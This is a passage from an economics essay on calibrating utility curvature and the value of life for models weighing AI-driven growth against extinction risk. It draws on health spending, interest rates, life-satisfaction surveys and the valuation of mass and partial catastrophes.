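The same formula can predict the share of health spending in 1950 from the actual share in 2000. Consumption grew about 2.8-fold between those years. With v = 6, the predicted share for 1950 is 13% for γ = 1, 8% for γ = 1.5, 4% for γ = 2 and 1% for γ = 3. The actual share was 5.2%, closest to the prediction for γ = 2, so health spending points to a higher curvature than the VSL estimates do.

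This shortcut assumes that η is constant. For their full model, Hall and Jones estimated how mortality responds to health spending in 20 age groups. Mortality has a strong trend, but so do spending, education, smoking and pollution, so their effects on it are hard to separate. Hall and Jones therefore assumed that medical technology and spending together caused two-thirds of the decline in mortality from causes other than accidents and homicides. Under this assumption, a 1% increase in health inputs lowers mortality by 0.25% to 0.40% in the age groups that gained most, but by only 0.04% among the oldest.

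Because the returns diminish, v has to rise quickly for the best health share to rise. The share slowly falls with γ = 1.01 but rises with γ = 2, passing 30% by 2050 in most versions of the model. The full range for 2050 is 23% to 45%.

The model can also be used to check the level of the VSL. With a VSL of $3 million, the best share to spend on health in 2000 was close to the share Americans actually spent. With $5 million, it was 28%, almost double. The $10 million common in AI papers is about $5.5 million in 2000 dollars, so anyone who uses it with this model has to conclude that Americans spent far too little on health, or that health care does less for survival than Hall and Jones estimated.

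The share kept rising after 2000, and Jones later put it at more than 17% of GDP, up from about 5% in 1960. But outside the pandemic it has stayed at roughly 17% or 18% since about 2010, while consumption per person has grown by about a quarter. According to the simple formula with γ = 2, that growth should have raised the share to about 21%. Logarithmic utility predicts an increase of only half a point.

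### Other explanations for health spending

The leading alternative explanation for rising health spending is that medicine can do more than it could in 1950, and much of what it can now do is expensive. Hall and Jones accept this but consider it incomplete, because people choose whether to invent and use expensive treatments. In their view, people invent and buy these treatments because the value of life has risen.

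Insurance may also be responsible, since patients who pay little of the cost have less reason to refuse care, and inventors have less reason to make it cheap. Hall and Jones reply that the health share has risen in nearly every rich country, even though these countries pay for care in different ways. The peculiarities of American insurance are therefore probably not the main cause, although most of the other countries also shield patients from prices.

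Higher prices for medical care could raise the share without any change in how people value life. A consultation takes a doctor about as long as it did decades ago, while factories have become much more productive, so medical care gets more expensive relative to manufactured goods. In Hall and Jones's model this wouldn't affect the share, because people respond to a higher price by buying proportionately less care. If people cut back less than that, spending rises with the price, and someone using the model would wrongly attribute the increase to v.

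The evidence that fits the model least well is that richer people within the United States spend a smaller fraction of their income on health. The model predicts the opposite. Hall and Jones argue that insurance hides the effect, and note that highly paid office workers seem to exercise more even though their time is worth more. This reply is weak, as they more or less concede by calling for better data.

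They also cited two studies for the claim that the value of life grows about twice as fast as income. One was by Costa and Kahn, whose estimates are somewhat lower. The other was an early draft of the Taiwanese study, titled *Survival is a Luxury Good*. The version published in 2022 made the title a question and concluded that the income elasticity was no larger than 1.

Each of these explanations means that less of the rise in health spending is due to income, which lowers the γ that fits the data. The 1950 comparison is therefore better read as an upper limit on γ of about 2 than as an estimate.

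### Trammell's test with interest rates

The tests so far assume that the utility function stays the same for decades. The economist Philip Trammell found a way to track utility without this assumption. The value of a life-year is u/u′, so utility is the value of a life-year multiplied by marginal utility. The VSL shows how fast the value of a life-year grows, and interest rates can show how fast marginal utility falls.

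Suppose a saver can earn 5% and discounts the future at 1% a year. If she expected a dollar to be worth as much to her next year as it is now, she would save more. She is content with her current saving only if she expects the marginal utility of a dollar to fall by about 4%. In general,

growth of utility = growth of the VSL + discount rate − interest rate

where using the VSL instead of the value of a life-year gives the utility of a person's whole remaining life. Everything can be in current dollars, so the method needs no price index, and it allows for new products, better health and changing tastes.

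Trammell applied it to Costa and Kahn's estimates for men aged 18 to 30, using the return on three-month Treasury bills as the interest rate. Even with no discounting, the utility of life rose more than sixfold between 1940 and 1980. For comparison, he applied a logarithmic function that reaches zero at $1,000 a year to the growth of real consumption, which gave an increase of 46%.

He then tried to make the gap go away:

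- Young men in 1940 may have expected to die in the war. Leaving out 1940, utility still more than tripled from 1950 to 1980.
- Men in their twenties expect to earn more later, so their own marginal utility falls faster than it does from one generation to the next. Correcting for this would make utility grow faster.
- People also pay for safety to avoid a painful early death. This adds a constant to what the VSL measures, so utility itself must have grown faster than the total.
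- The VSL may have grown more slowly than Costa and Kahn estimate. An elasticity of 0.5 shrinks the gap but doesn't close it.
- People who bought Treasury bills may have been unusually worried about the future. With a hypothetical safe return of 7% a year, utility still grew by 61% from 1940 to 1980.

The last check is less reassuring over a longer period. For 1940 to 2024, Trammell and Jones put VSL growth at 6.0% a year in current dollars, the interest rate at 4.7% and the discount rate at 1%. These figures imply that utility grew by 2.3% a year, or about sevenfold over the whole period. But each extra point on the interest rate lowers that annual growth by a point. If the right rate is four points above the Treasury bill rate, Trammell and Jones calculate that lifetime utility has fallen by more than half since 1940. Stocks have returned more than that, so the result depends heavily on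 the choice of a safe rate.

### What his explanations mean for a constant ū

Trammell offers five explanations for the gap and takes his result as weak evidence for each, because the gap seems too large for any one of them to explain alone. The explanations have very different consequences for the calibration.

Utility may have grown much faster than consumption figures suggest. Trammell thinks new products are a large part of the reason, since most people would value unlimited amounts of everything on sale in London in 1500 less than enough of what was on sale there in 2025. If so, a fixed ū is a mistake, because with γ = 2 it limits utility to 7 no matter what is invented. But letting ū rise over time, with no other change, would make the VSL grow even faster, and the fixed function already predicts too much growth. New products must also have kept marginal utility high by giving richer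 people something worth buying, so the whole utility curve has to change. If new products raise marginal utility by more than they raise utility, the VSL could even fall.

If instead the VSL grew more slowly than Costa and Kahn found, ū can stay constant and γ should be lower.

People may also have come to rate death as worse, for example because fewer believe in heaven or because they put more weight on staying alive for others. Since ū measures how much better people rate life than death, it would have risen without life becoming more enjoyable. The current ū would still predict what people pay for safety now, but because it would reflect present attitudes, there would be no reason to expect it to hold for richer people in the future.

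Beliefs about danger may also have changed. If workers once underestimated the risks of coal mining and now judge them correctly, today's ū is accurate and the old estimates were too low. If they now exaggerate the risks, today's ū is too high.

Finally, marginal utility may have fallen faster than savers expected, perhaps because they were saving for a disaster that never came. This explanation makes it easiest to keep ū constant, but it requires a large and persistent error. In Trammell and Jones's baseline, marginal utility after inflation has hardly changed since 1940. With a fixed utility function and consumption growing by about 2% a year, it would fall by 2% a year if γ = 1 and 4% if γ = 2. Savers would have had to be wrong by that much, in the same direction, for 84 years.

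### Which calibrations pass

Of Jones's three values for γ, γ = 1 (logarithmic utility) fits the VSL evidence best. It implies an elasticity of 1.2, which is higher than most estimates from comparisons between people and lower than most from comparisons over time. It also overstates the growth of the VSL since 1940 by less than the other two values do. A γ of up to about 1.5 is also defensible, given Costa and Kahn's results and the long rise in health spending.

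The case for γ = 2 holds only if income explains nearly all of that rise, and even then the function fits the history of the VSL very poorly. With γ = 3 the calibration fails both tests, because it implies a negative VSL for Americans in 1940 and almost no health spending in 1950.

The evidence for γ = 2 from saving and asset prices still stands, but it concerns marginal utility, and a function can fit marginal utility and still give the wrong growth in the value of life. The difference between γ = 1 and γ = 2 hardly matters for small changes around today's consumption. But if AI raised consumption tenfold, v would rise from 6 to 8.3 with γ = 1 and to 69 with γ = 2. With the elasticity of 1 that government agencies use, it would stay at 6.

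## Cross-checking with surveys of life satisfaction

Researchers can also estimate how good it is to be alive without using what people pay for safety. They ask people how satisfied they are with their lives on a scale from 0 to 10, and which score would be no better than being dead. The relationship between satisfaction and income then converts the difference between the two scores into consumption. This gives another estimate of the life-year ratio v to compare with the VSL-based estimate of about 6.

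### The formula

Suppose reported satisfaction s measures flow utility and rises with the logarithm of consumption:

s = a + b log c

The neutral point, n, is the score at which a life is neither better nor worse than being dead, so a year of life is worth s − n points. A 1% rise in consumption adds about b/100 points. At that rate, a whole year's consumption is worth b points, and the value of the year in units of consumption is

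v = (s − n)/b

For example, if s = 7 and b = 0.5, a neutral point of 0 gives v = 14, a neutral point of 2 gives v = 10, and a neutral point of 5 gives v = 4. Getting v = 6 would require a neutral point of 4. For logarithmic utility with c = 1, ū equals v.

The formula also works for other curvatures if b is the slope at the consumption level in question. With logarithmic utility, b is the same at every level, so an economist can use an estimate from richer or poorer people.

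### How much income adds to satisfaction

*Can we trust wellbeing surveys?* (Samuelsson, Dupret et al., 2023) cites an average UK life satisfaction of 6.94 in 2020. b is much less certain. HM Treasury's *Wellbeing discussion paper* (2021) lists estimates from 0.13 to about 2, and that range alone changes v by a factor of 15.

The lowest estimate comes from following British people between the ages of 34 and 42. International surveys give a b of about 0.5, but these are correlations, and b would be too high if being satisfied helps people earn more. Lotteries avoid this problem because winners are chosen by chance. A study of Swedish winners found a long-run b of 0.35 to 0.50, and a study of the large income changes in East Germany after reunification found 0.5.

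Two British estimates are much higher. The estimate of 1.7 is based on the short-run effect of small lottery wins. The estimate of 1.96 comes from an experiment in which 282 people each made ten choices that showed how much they would pay for higher satisfaction. Like the VSL, it measures willingness to pay, so it isn't an independent check. The long-run Swedish range is the best one to use here because growth from AI would presumably last.

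### Where people put the neutral point

The usual source for the neutral point is a survey of 75 British people by Peasgood and colleagues, who estimated it at about 2. They used time trade-offs, a method from health economics in which people say how much life they would give up to avoid living in a worse state. The survey is still unpublished, and HM Treasury notes in its paper that respondents found the bottom of the satisfaction scale hard to imagine.

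The Happier Lives Institute, a research group that compares charities by their effect on wellbeing, advises against relying on it. Its review, *Current estimates of the neutral point and some conceptual notes* (Dupret and Plant, 2026), collects eight results. They include surveys by the research groups IDinsight and Rethink Priorities, and a larger survey whose design Jamison and Shukla (2021) registered in *Experimental online surveys on normative preferences and judgements, and perceptions about wellbeing*.

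| Survey | Respondents | What it asked | Neutral point |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDinsight | 70, Ghana and Kenya | At what point is life worse than dying? | 0.56 |
| Samuelsson and colleagues | 79, UK | At what level would life stop being worth living? | 1.26 |
| Peasgood and colleagues | 75, UK | Time trade-offs | 2.00 |
| Jamison and Shukla | 1,800, UK, Brazil and China | Comparison of policies that save people from dying | 2.39 |
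| Rethink Priorities | 35, probably UK | At what level would you rather be alive than dead? | 2.49 |
| Jamison and Shukla | 1,800, UK, Brazil and China | Comparison of policies that save people from non-existence | 2.54 |
| Samuelsson and colleagues | 128, UK | Where are you as satisfied as you are dissatisfied? | 5.30 |
| Rethink Priorities | 101, probably UK | What level is minimally acceptable for living an extra year? | 6.05 |

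The average is 2.82, or 2.58 when larger samples count for more, though that second figure mostly reflects Jamison and Shukla's survey. The two highest results come from questions that don't ask people to compare life with death or non-existence. Without them the average is 1.9. The calibration needs the point at which people are indifferent between being alive and being dead, so a value near 2 is better supported than 2.8. (The Rethink Priorities and Jamison and Shukla scales also mix several kinds of wellbeing, so their scores may not match scores for life satisfaction.)

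### The ratio with current estimates

The table uses the British average of 6.94. Its first row uses HM Treasury's assumption that the neutral point is 1.

| Neutral point | b = 0.13 | b = 0.35 | b = 0.5 | b = 1.96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45.7 | 17.0 | 11.9 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 38.0 | 14.1 | 9.9 | 2.5 |
| 2.82 | 31.7 | 11.8 | 8.2 | 2.1 |
| 5.30 | 12.6 | 4.7 | 3.3 | 0.8 |

With a neutral point of 2 and the Swedish range for b, the ratio v is about 10 to 14. A ratio of 10 corresponds to a VSL of $16 million for someone with 40 years left who consumes $40,000 a year, somewhat more than American agencies use. So the satisfaction data suggest that 6 is too low, but they are too imprecise to rule it out. With the same neutral point, a b of 0.82 would lower the ratio to 6.

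The survey in Ghana and Kenya allows a comparison of both methods in one poor population. Respondents' average satisfaction was 2.8, and doubling consumption was associated with a 0.4-point increase, so b was about 0.58. The neutral point in the same survey was 0.56, which gives a v of 3.9. If the neutral point were instead 2.82, the average across all the studies, the typical respondent would be no better off than dead.

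The same project asked people what they would pay to reduce their risk of death. *Lessons from Applying Value of Statistical Life and Alternate Methods* (Redfern, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports a VSL of about $67,000 to $90,000 for people with average consumption of $329 a year. That is 200 to 275 years of consumption, or a v of 5 to 7 if they have 40 years left to live. But the VSL is adjusted for low local prices, and the $329 may not be. If it isn't, and local prices are about 40% of American ones, v is only 2 to 3. The satisfaction estimate lies between these two ranges, which is moderately encouraging because the methods have little in common.

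These numbers are also evidence about the curvature γ. If γ were 2, b would be inversely proportional to consumption. For a poor Kenyan who consumes one-fortieth as much as a Swede whose b is 0.35, doubling consumption should then raise satisfaction by 7 points, compared with 0.4 in the survey. The survey result is only a correlation, and Kenyans and Swedes may use the scale differently, but a discrepancy this large is good evidence that γ is much closer to 1.

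### The UK's price for a point of satisfaction

Conversely, the British government puts a price on life satisfaction. HM Treasury's *Wellbeing guidance for appraisal* (2021) values one point of life satisfaction for one person for one year at £13,000 in 2019 prices, with a range of £10,000 to £16,000. The Centre for Economic Performance at the London School of Economics puts the current value at £15,920 in 2024 prices. HM Treasury's *The Green Book 2026* (2026) keeps the measure and refers to the 2021 guidance for its value. Westminster Brief's *Green Book Wellbeing Guidance* (2026) records that when a member of parliament asked in June 2026 whether that guidance would be updated, the Chancellor announced no revision.

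If a point of life satisfaction is worth £13,000 a year and the neutral point is 1, a year of life for the average Briton is worth 5.94 × £13,000, or about £77,000. The official range for the value of a point gives £59,000 to £95,000. If median income is about £29,000, the central figure is 2.7 years' income, less than half of Jones's ratio.

This can't count as evidence against the ratio of 6, because the price of a point of satisfaction comes largely from the value of a life-year. HM Treasury based the low end on £70,158, the official value of a year in full health, which rests on a 1999 study of willingness to pay to avoid risks. It assumed that healthy people have a satisfaction of about 8 and that 1 is as bad as death, so it divided by 7 to get £10,023. The high end comes from the choice experiment with 282 people. Multiplying the price by the points in a year of life mostly undoes the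 division. A study for the Health and Safety Executive has since examined whether the underlying value of a life-year needs new research.

The lottery evidence, with b = 0.35, gives a very different price of about £80,000 for one point of life satisfaction for one year, which is more than the government's value for the entire year of life. In its paper, HM Treasury considers this implausible and mentions that the same method values each trip to the cinema at about £50.

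The official price implies a b of about 2.2, more than four times the top of the Swedish range, so either one of the numbers is wrong or they measure different things. HM Treasury wanted a price consistent with the values government departments already use, so that departments can compare a hospital with a library. That is a sensible aim for budgeting, but it isn't evidence that b is 2.2.

One study provides some independent support for the official price. It found that a noticeable one-off loss of about £9,000 lowered life satisfaction by one point for a year. But people usually mind a loss more than they enjoy an equal gain, and the study measured an immediate effect, so it is more relevant to a cut in someone's income than to decades of growth.

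### Whether the scale is even and shared

The formula treats the step from 2 to 3 as equal to the step from 7 to 8. If each step below 5 were worth twice as much as a step above 5, the distance from 2 to 7 would be 8 units instead of 5, and v would be 16 instead of 10 with b = 0.5. If each step below 5 were worth half as much as a step above 5, v would be 7.

In the pilot by Samuelsson and colleagues, 56% of the 128 respondents said they use the scale evenly. Respondents also rated objective quantities, such as the width of an angle, and their ratings were close to proportional except near the ends of the scale. This only weakly supports even spacing, because people may rate angles differently from their lives, and because the low end, where ratings were less proportional, matters most for locating the neutral point.

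People may also mean different things by the same number. About 34% of respondents took a 10 to be the most satisfied any human could be, while 42% took it to be the most satisfied they could personally become. This matters less for v than for comparisons between people. If someone scores everything one point higher than her neighbor does, s and n both rise by one and s − n stays the same. If someone spreads her answers over twice as much of the scale, s − n and b both double, so v doesn't change.

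This cross-check only works if s, n and b come from the same people. Respondents in the pilot had an average satisfaction of s = 6.40 and a neutral point of n = 1.26, so with b = 0.5 the ratio is 10.3. Combining the national average satisfaction of 6.94 with the pilot's neutral point gives 11.4 instead.

The limit at 10 is less of a problem than it looks, because with b = 0.5, a person at 7 would need 400 times her current consumption to reach it. A tenfold increase would bring her only to 8.2.

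### Whether neutral means no better than dead

On one natural view, a life is worth living if the person is more satisfied than dissatisfied, which would put the neutral point at about 5. Dupret and Plant consider 5 at least a principled choice. It would also imply that extending the lives of the many people worldwide who report scores below 5 is harmful.

A neutral point of 0 implies that no life can be bad, because nobody can report a score below 0. In the Effective Altruism Forum discussion of the pilot, one commenter accepted this, saying that existing is always better than not existing. An author replied that others think a life of unrelenting suffering could be worse than death, and that it can be rational for people to want to end their lives.

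Dupret and Plant suggest that the right neutral point depends on what wellbeing is. If wellbeing is happiness, a year of life is good for someone who is happy overall, whatever she thinks of her life, so the neutral point on a happiness scale would be about 5. If wellbeing is satisfaction with life, people may be entitled to decide for themselves which lives are worth continuing. Both views could fit the surveys if people expect to be neither happy nor unhappy when their life satisfaction is about 2.

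The calibration can avoid some of this dispute because it needs the score at which people would actually be indifferent, even if a philosopher would say they should be indifferent at a different score.

Health economists face a similar problem. They score health from 1 for full health to 0 for dead, so they have to give negative scores to states people consider worse than death. *Drop Dead* (2020), a paper from the Office of Health Economics, points out that there is no agreement on how low these scores can go, and questions whether the scale needs death as its zero. A model of extinction still has to compare being alive with being dead.

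### Whether people can judge it

Half the respondents in the pilot spent no more than 12.5 seconds on the question of when life would stop being worth living. In an earlier trial with 24 people, many gave very high neutral points. Samuelsson and colleagues considered such answers nonsensical and simplified the survey. They also suspect that some people imagined a temporary low, or felt that it would be wrong to call any life not worth living.

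About 48% of the answers were 0. Some people who answered 0 may think that even a life at 0 is well worth living, but they could not report a lower neutral point on the scale. If so, the average of 1.26 is too high.

HM Treasury lowered Peasgood's figure from 2 to 1, partly because the share of people who report a satisfaction of 2 or less is much larger than the 0.01% who take their own lives. This argument is weak because people with very low satisfaction may expect to recover, fear dying or stay alive for their families. Their survival therefore doesn't show that they think a life spent permanently at 2 is better than death.

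Better surveys could help locate the neutral point. In Jamison and Shukla's design, randomly chosen respondents explain their reasoning on two of the questions, which should show whether people answer differently when they have to think harder. At b = 0.5, moving the neutral point from 2 to 1 raises v by 2, so even a modest improvement in the estimate would be useful.

### Adaptation to circumstances

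The long-run b is low partly because people get used to being richer. If a raise makes someone happier for only a year, extra consumption is worth less to her than she expected, and the high v is correct.

She may instead have changed how she uses the scale. If her life keeps getting better but she still reports a 7 because she compares it with the lives of richer friends, then b is too low and v is too high. Changes like this could help explain the Easterlin paradox, the finding that richer people report higher satisfaction but that long-run economic growth doesn't seem to raise a country's average. If b were zero for the whole country, v would be infinite and no amount of growth would justify any risk of death.

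Comparison with others can also make growth less valuable, even if the scale doesn't change. A lottery winner gets richer than her neighbors, but in a model of AI-driven growth the neighbors get richer too. If part of her gain in satisfaction comes from being richer than them, the Swedish b is too high for that model and v should be above 10 to 14.

### What satisfaction data can correct

HM Treasury doesn't expect satisfaction-based values to match willingness to pay unless people choose whatever maximizes their own satisfaction. Its example from Anglian Water, a water company, puts the cost of sewage flooding inside a home at £145,220 based on the occupants' life satisfaction and £101,500 based on what customers said they would pay. For sewage flooding outside the home, the figures are £16,375 and £7,200. The satisfaction data came from people whose homes had flooded, while the payments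 were for reducing a hypothetical risk. Both satisfaction figures use the official price of £13,000 a point. Using the long-run lottery estimates instead would make them roughly four to six times as high.

Satisfaction data can correct for people's mistakes about how much money will affect their satisfaction. Suppose a woman is 5 points above her neutral point and expects a b of 0.83, but she gets used to extra money and her b turns out to be 0.5. She pays for safety as if v were 6, although by her own later reports a year of life is worth 10 years' consumption to her. Economists should use 10 to work out what would make her life go best, but 6 to predict what she will pay.

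The method also avoids several problems with wage data, because s, n and b don't depend on how well people judge small risks or on whether workers can bargain for hazard pay.

The cross-check can't correct people's mistakes about death, because the neutral point is itself a stated preference about being dead. It also leaves out some of what people pay for. A mother may pay a lot to stay alive until her children are grown, even if her satisfaction is only 3. Part of that payment is for the children's sake, but respondents in the pilot were told to ignore the effects of their lives on others. Adding the children's interests to s − n (satisfaction minus the neutral point) would require a separate estimate of how much her death would harm them.

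## Extending the value from one death to everyone's

Wages, safety purchases and surveys provide evidence of how much people value avoiding one person's death when the rest of the world carries on. To apply that evidence to AI, economists treat human extinction as the simultaneous death of everyone alive. In their models, a 10% chance of extinction is as bad as the certain death of 10% of the population.

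Suppose N people each have a utility of u₀ without AI. AI would raise this to u₁, but it has a probability δ of killing everyone. Adopting it raises expected welfare if

(1 − δ) × N × u₁ > N × u₀

N cancels from both sides, leaving δ < 1 − u₀/u₁, so the acceptable risk is the same for eight people as for eight billion. It is also the same if AI is certain to kill a randomly chosen fraction δ of the population, because the (1 − δ) × N survivors would each have utility u₁.

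In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones explains that his planner treats these cases alike because each individual has the same chance of dying in both. He adds that many people instinctively treat them differently, and that this could justify accepting less risk.

N cancels only if the people who pay are also the people who benefit. If the United States alone paid for a safety project that protected the whole world, 330 million people would pay to protect about 8 billion, or about 24 people per American.

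### From small risks to large ones

Shulman and Thornley write in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that VSL studies often use a change in risk of around 1 in 10,000. Papers on AI apply the results to risks of 1% or more, at least a hundred times as large.

The table is for someone with v = 6 who expects to consume the same amount every year for the rest of her life. It shows the largest permanent cut in consumption she would accept to remove a risk of immediate death, and the smallest permanent raise that would persuade her to take on the risk. The second column is the risk multiplied by 6.

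| Risk of death | Risk × 6 | Largest cut, γ = 1 | Largest cut, γ = 2 | Smallest raise, γ = 1 | Smallest raise, γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.06% | 0.06% | 0.06% | 0.06% | 0.06% |
| 1% | 6% | 5.8% | 5.7% | 6.2% | 6.5% |
| 10% | 60% | 45% | 37.5% | 95% | 200% |
| 50% | 300% | 95% | 75% | About 40,000% | No raise is enough |

Multiplying the VSL by the risk of death works well for risks up to about 1%. At a 10% risk, with γ = 2, she would give up 37.5% of her consumption to remove the risk, but would want her consumption to triple before accepting it. This is because an extra dollar is worth less to her the more she already consumes. For large risks, the multiplication therefore overstates what people would pay to remove the risk and understates the growth in consumption that would compensate them for accepting it.

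Models of AI can avoid this error by using the VSL only to set ū and the full utility function for everything else. Martin and Pindyck (2020), in *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes*, defend their use of the VSL in this way. They also cite a study that estimated a VSL of $8.4 million but found that people would pay only $447,000 to avoid certain death. The calibrated function also implies that people would pay much less than the VSL to avoid certain death, because nobody can pay more than she has.

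How quickly people have to pay also matters. Someone with v = 6, γ = 2, consumption of $40,000 and 40 years left would pay about $90,600 to remove a 1% risk if she could spread the cost over those years, but only $28,200 if she had to pay it all from one year's consumption. An individual can borrow to spread the cost, but humanity has nobody to borrow from. Martin and Pindyck calculate that a standard VSL makes American lives worth about $3,000 trillion, nearly four times the value of the country's GDP over the next 40 years. One percent of that is $30 trillion, or roughly a year's GDP.

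If people misjudge small risks but understand large ones, the calibration starts from the wrong v, and using the full function doesn't correct this. This is a stronger objection to the extrapolation than the size of the risk alone.

The objection also depends on how much a policy changes the risk. Shulman and Thornley consider a set of projects that would lower the probability of a catastrophe killing at least 5 billion people by 0.1 percentage points over a decade. This would reduce each American's risk of dying by about 0.055 percentage points, or 1 in 1,800, which isn't far outside the range that VSL studies cover.

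### People not yet born

The VSL comes from people who can take a job, buy a smoke detector or answer a survey. *The benefits of coronavirus suppression* points out that markets don't reflect the preferences of children or future generations, so an economist who wants to count future people has to add them by assumption.

In his 2025 paper, Jones leaves them out of his main results, then adds a term for them:

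W_F = N_F × V_F

V_F is the value of an average future person's life. Jones sets it to twice the value of a present person's remaining life, because a newborn has about twice as many years left as a 40-year-old. N_F is the effective number of future people relative to the current population, and he sets it to 1. The total at stake then triples, which nearly doubles the spending he recommends. He considers these numbers conservative, since future people may be richer and live longer.

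Future people are harder to notice in *The A.I. Dilemma*, where they enter through the birth rate. With γ = 2, no AI and a birth rate of 1%, about 34% of total welfare in the second model belongs to people who haven't been born yet. If the birth rate is 2%, their share is 51%, and if it is zero, they have no share. All three cases give the same acceptable risk, because Jones specifies only the planner's discount rate minus the birth rate. A reader therefore can't tell how much of the result comes from concern for future people and how much from patience. (Giving the future more weight lowers the acceptable risk in this model, unless AI also helps people live longer.)

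Births in the model are proportional to population, so killing 10% of people today makes every later generation 10% smaller. This makes the certain death of 10% of people equivalent to a 10% chance of extinction, even when future people count. But real survivors might rebuild the population. Suppose present lives are worth 1 in total and future lives are worth 2, as in Jones's 2025 example. The expected loss from a 10% chance of extinction is then 0.3, while the loss from the certain death of 10% of people is only 0.1 if the population soon recovers.

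Growiec and Prettner (2025) explain this in terms of hedging in *The Paradox of Doom*. A selfish person cares only about her total chance of dying, so she discounts the future at her own death rate plus the extinction rate. Someone who cares about her family line can rely on births to replace ordinary deaths. If ten relatives each face an independent 10% risk of death, the chance that all of them die is one in ten billion. If they share a single 10% risk, that chance is one in ten, although the expected number of deaths is one in both cases.

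In a family line of constant size, births cancel ordinary deaths, so only the extinction rate remains in the discount rate. If the family is growing, someone who cares about her descendants' total wellbeing subtracts the family's growth rate from the discount rate, while someone who cares only about their average wellbeing doesn't.

Counting every possible future person equally can make extinction outweigh everything else. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has estimated that humanity's future could contain 10^16 or more lives. On that estimate, lowering the risk of extinction by one in a million would save 10 billion lives in expectation, more than the number of people alive now. Shulman and Thornley argue that no democratic government could act on this, because it would have to build sealed underground colonies, pay scientists to avoid slightly risky research, and cut pensions and medical care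 to fund these measures. They base their own case on people alive today, and calculate that about 80% of the American life-years saved by preventing a catastrophe in 2035 would be lived by Americans already alive in 2025.

W_F is therefore an ethical choice and should appear separately from the value derived from the VSL. Otherwise a reader could think that this view about future generations was estimated from wages.

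### Families, grief and unfinished work

When Rosen set the utility of death to zero, he assumed a person with no heirs and no concern for others. Most people care about others, so what happens after they die affects how bad death is for them. If an ordinary death has a utility of zero, a mother's utility if her children die with her must be below zero. Suppose it is −1 for every year she would have lived. She then loses 7 a year in an extinction instead of 6, so a 10% chance of extinction is as bad for her as an 11.7% chance of an ordinary death.

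Part of this correction may count the same loss twice. The planner already includes the children's own utility, so adding their mother's concern for it gives them extra weight. If she cares about their wellbeing as a whole, and not only their survival, that extra weight also applies to what they would gain from AI. Her concern then multiplies both sides of the comparison and cancels, as N did.

A person's other attachments don't cancel out so easily. A historian may want people to read her books after she dies, and a cancer researcher may want someone to finish developing a cure. Extinction would defeat these aims, but an ordinary death usually wouldn't. Wage data don't measure the value of these aims, because when a worker dies on a construction site, other people are still alive to fulfill them.

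Bereavement works in the opposite direction. If 10% of people died at random, a survivor with ten close friends and relatives would have a 65% chance of losing at least one of them, but extinction would leave nobody to grieve. Some economists want to raise the VSL to include what families would pay to keep each other alive. If they do, they should subtract the part that reflects grief before applying the VSL to extinction.

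### Aversion to many deaths at once

A society may also dislike deaths in a large disaster more than the same number of scattered deaths. One way to model this is to make the badness of D deaths proportional to D^1.5 instead of D. Ten times as many deaths are then 31.6 times as bad, so a 10% chance of killing everyone is about 3.2 times as bad as the certain death of 10% of people.

However, this formula can recommend a higher risk of death for everybody. Suppose a government must choose between a 9% chance of extinction and a policy certain to kill a random 10% of the population. Under the formula, extinction is 2.8 times as bad, so the government should choose the policy that kills 10%. But people who care only about their own survival would all prefer the 9% risk.

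Intuitions about fairness don't all favor scattered deaths either. The gamble on extinction gives a 90% chance that nobody dies, and nobody has to live at the expense of others. A general aversion to mass death is therefore hard to justify by itself. The better reasons to give extinction extra weight are the loss of future people and of whatever survivors would have continued, and an economist can include these losses directly.

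### Catastrophes that kill part of the population

Martin and Pindyck (2020) model catastrophes, such as pandemics, that kill a random share of people and leave the survivors' consumption unchanged. They convert deaths into an equivalent loss of consumption. With γ = 2 and no constant, the utility of consuming 1 is −1. They use a VSL of seven times lifetime consumption, so death lowers utility by 7 units, to −8. Consuming one-eighth as much also gives a utility of −8, so death is equivalent to losing 87.5% of one's consumption.

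A pandemic that kills 5% of people, roughly as the 1918 flu did in Europe and the United States, lowers average utility from −1 to −1.35. A 26% cut in everyone's consumption would lower it by the same amount. If the pandemic killed 10%, the equivalent cut would be 41%.

One-eighth of average consumption is also the zero-utility level in Jones's function when v = 7. But Martin and Pindyck apply the fraction to each person's own consumption, so being alive is better than death at every income. The value of a life-year also stays at seven times consumption as people get richer, which matches the income elasticity of 1 that government agencies use. This makes their approach attractive for AI, but it needs a change to cover extinction. They justify giving the dead some utility by pointing to the people who inherit their wealth, but extinction would leave no heirs.

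In the more cautious scenario, a pandemic occurs every 50 years on average and kills about 4% of the population. With γ = 3, people would give up about 10% of their consumption forever to prevent such pandemics. Around 40% of that willingness to pay comes from the separate threat of economic collapse, because people who expect to be poorer have more to gain from avoiding further losses. Lowering the VSL to three times lifetime consumption roughly halves the willingness to pay.

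The amounts people would pay to prevent different catastrophes can't simply be added. Martin and Pindyck (2015) show this in *Averting Catastrophes* with two disasters that are certain to happen in the future and would each halve consumption. With γ = 2, people would give up 40% of their consumption, now and later, to prevent either one while the other remained, but only 60% to prevent both. Paying to prevent the first leaves them poorer, so further sacrifices hurt more.

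This can make it wrong to prevent a disaster even when prevention passes a cost-benefit test. Suppose preventing each disaster costs 35% of consumption, less than the 40% people would pay to prevent it.

| Policy | Consumption today | Consumption later | Total utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent neither | 1 | 0.25 | −5.00 |
| Prevent one | 0.65 | 0.325 | −4.62 |
| Prevent both | 0.42 | 0.42 | −4.73 |

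The best policy is to prevent exactly one catastrophe. So a government can't set its budgets for AI safety, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change by valuing each risk on its own.

A second danger raises the value of preventing the first in this example, but a second extinction risk can lower it. Suppose everyone pays now to remove the extinction risk from AI, and some other catastrophe has a 50% chance of killing them all soon afterwards. The same payment then saves only half as many expected years. Growiec and Prettner similarly conclude that a greater threat of extinction makes people less patient, which weakens their incentive to prevent it. This holds if most of the danger will remain whatever people do, but a project that removed the danger permanently would be worth more if the danger were greater.

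### How people judge extinction

The philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and one that kills everyone. He expected most people to see a bigger difference between peace and the 99% war than between the two wars, and he disagreed with them. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019), Schubert, Caviola and Faber tested his prediction with an unspecified catastrophe, and lowered the death toll from 99% to 80% to make recovery more plausible.

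They first asked people to rank the three outcomes. Those who put no catastrophe first and extinction last then said whether the difference was greater between no catastrophe and 80% dying or between 80% and 100% dying. The table gives the share who chose the second difference.

| Version of the question | UK public | US public | Oxford students | People committed to reducing existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
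| Basic | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras die instead of people | 44% | 35% | – | – |
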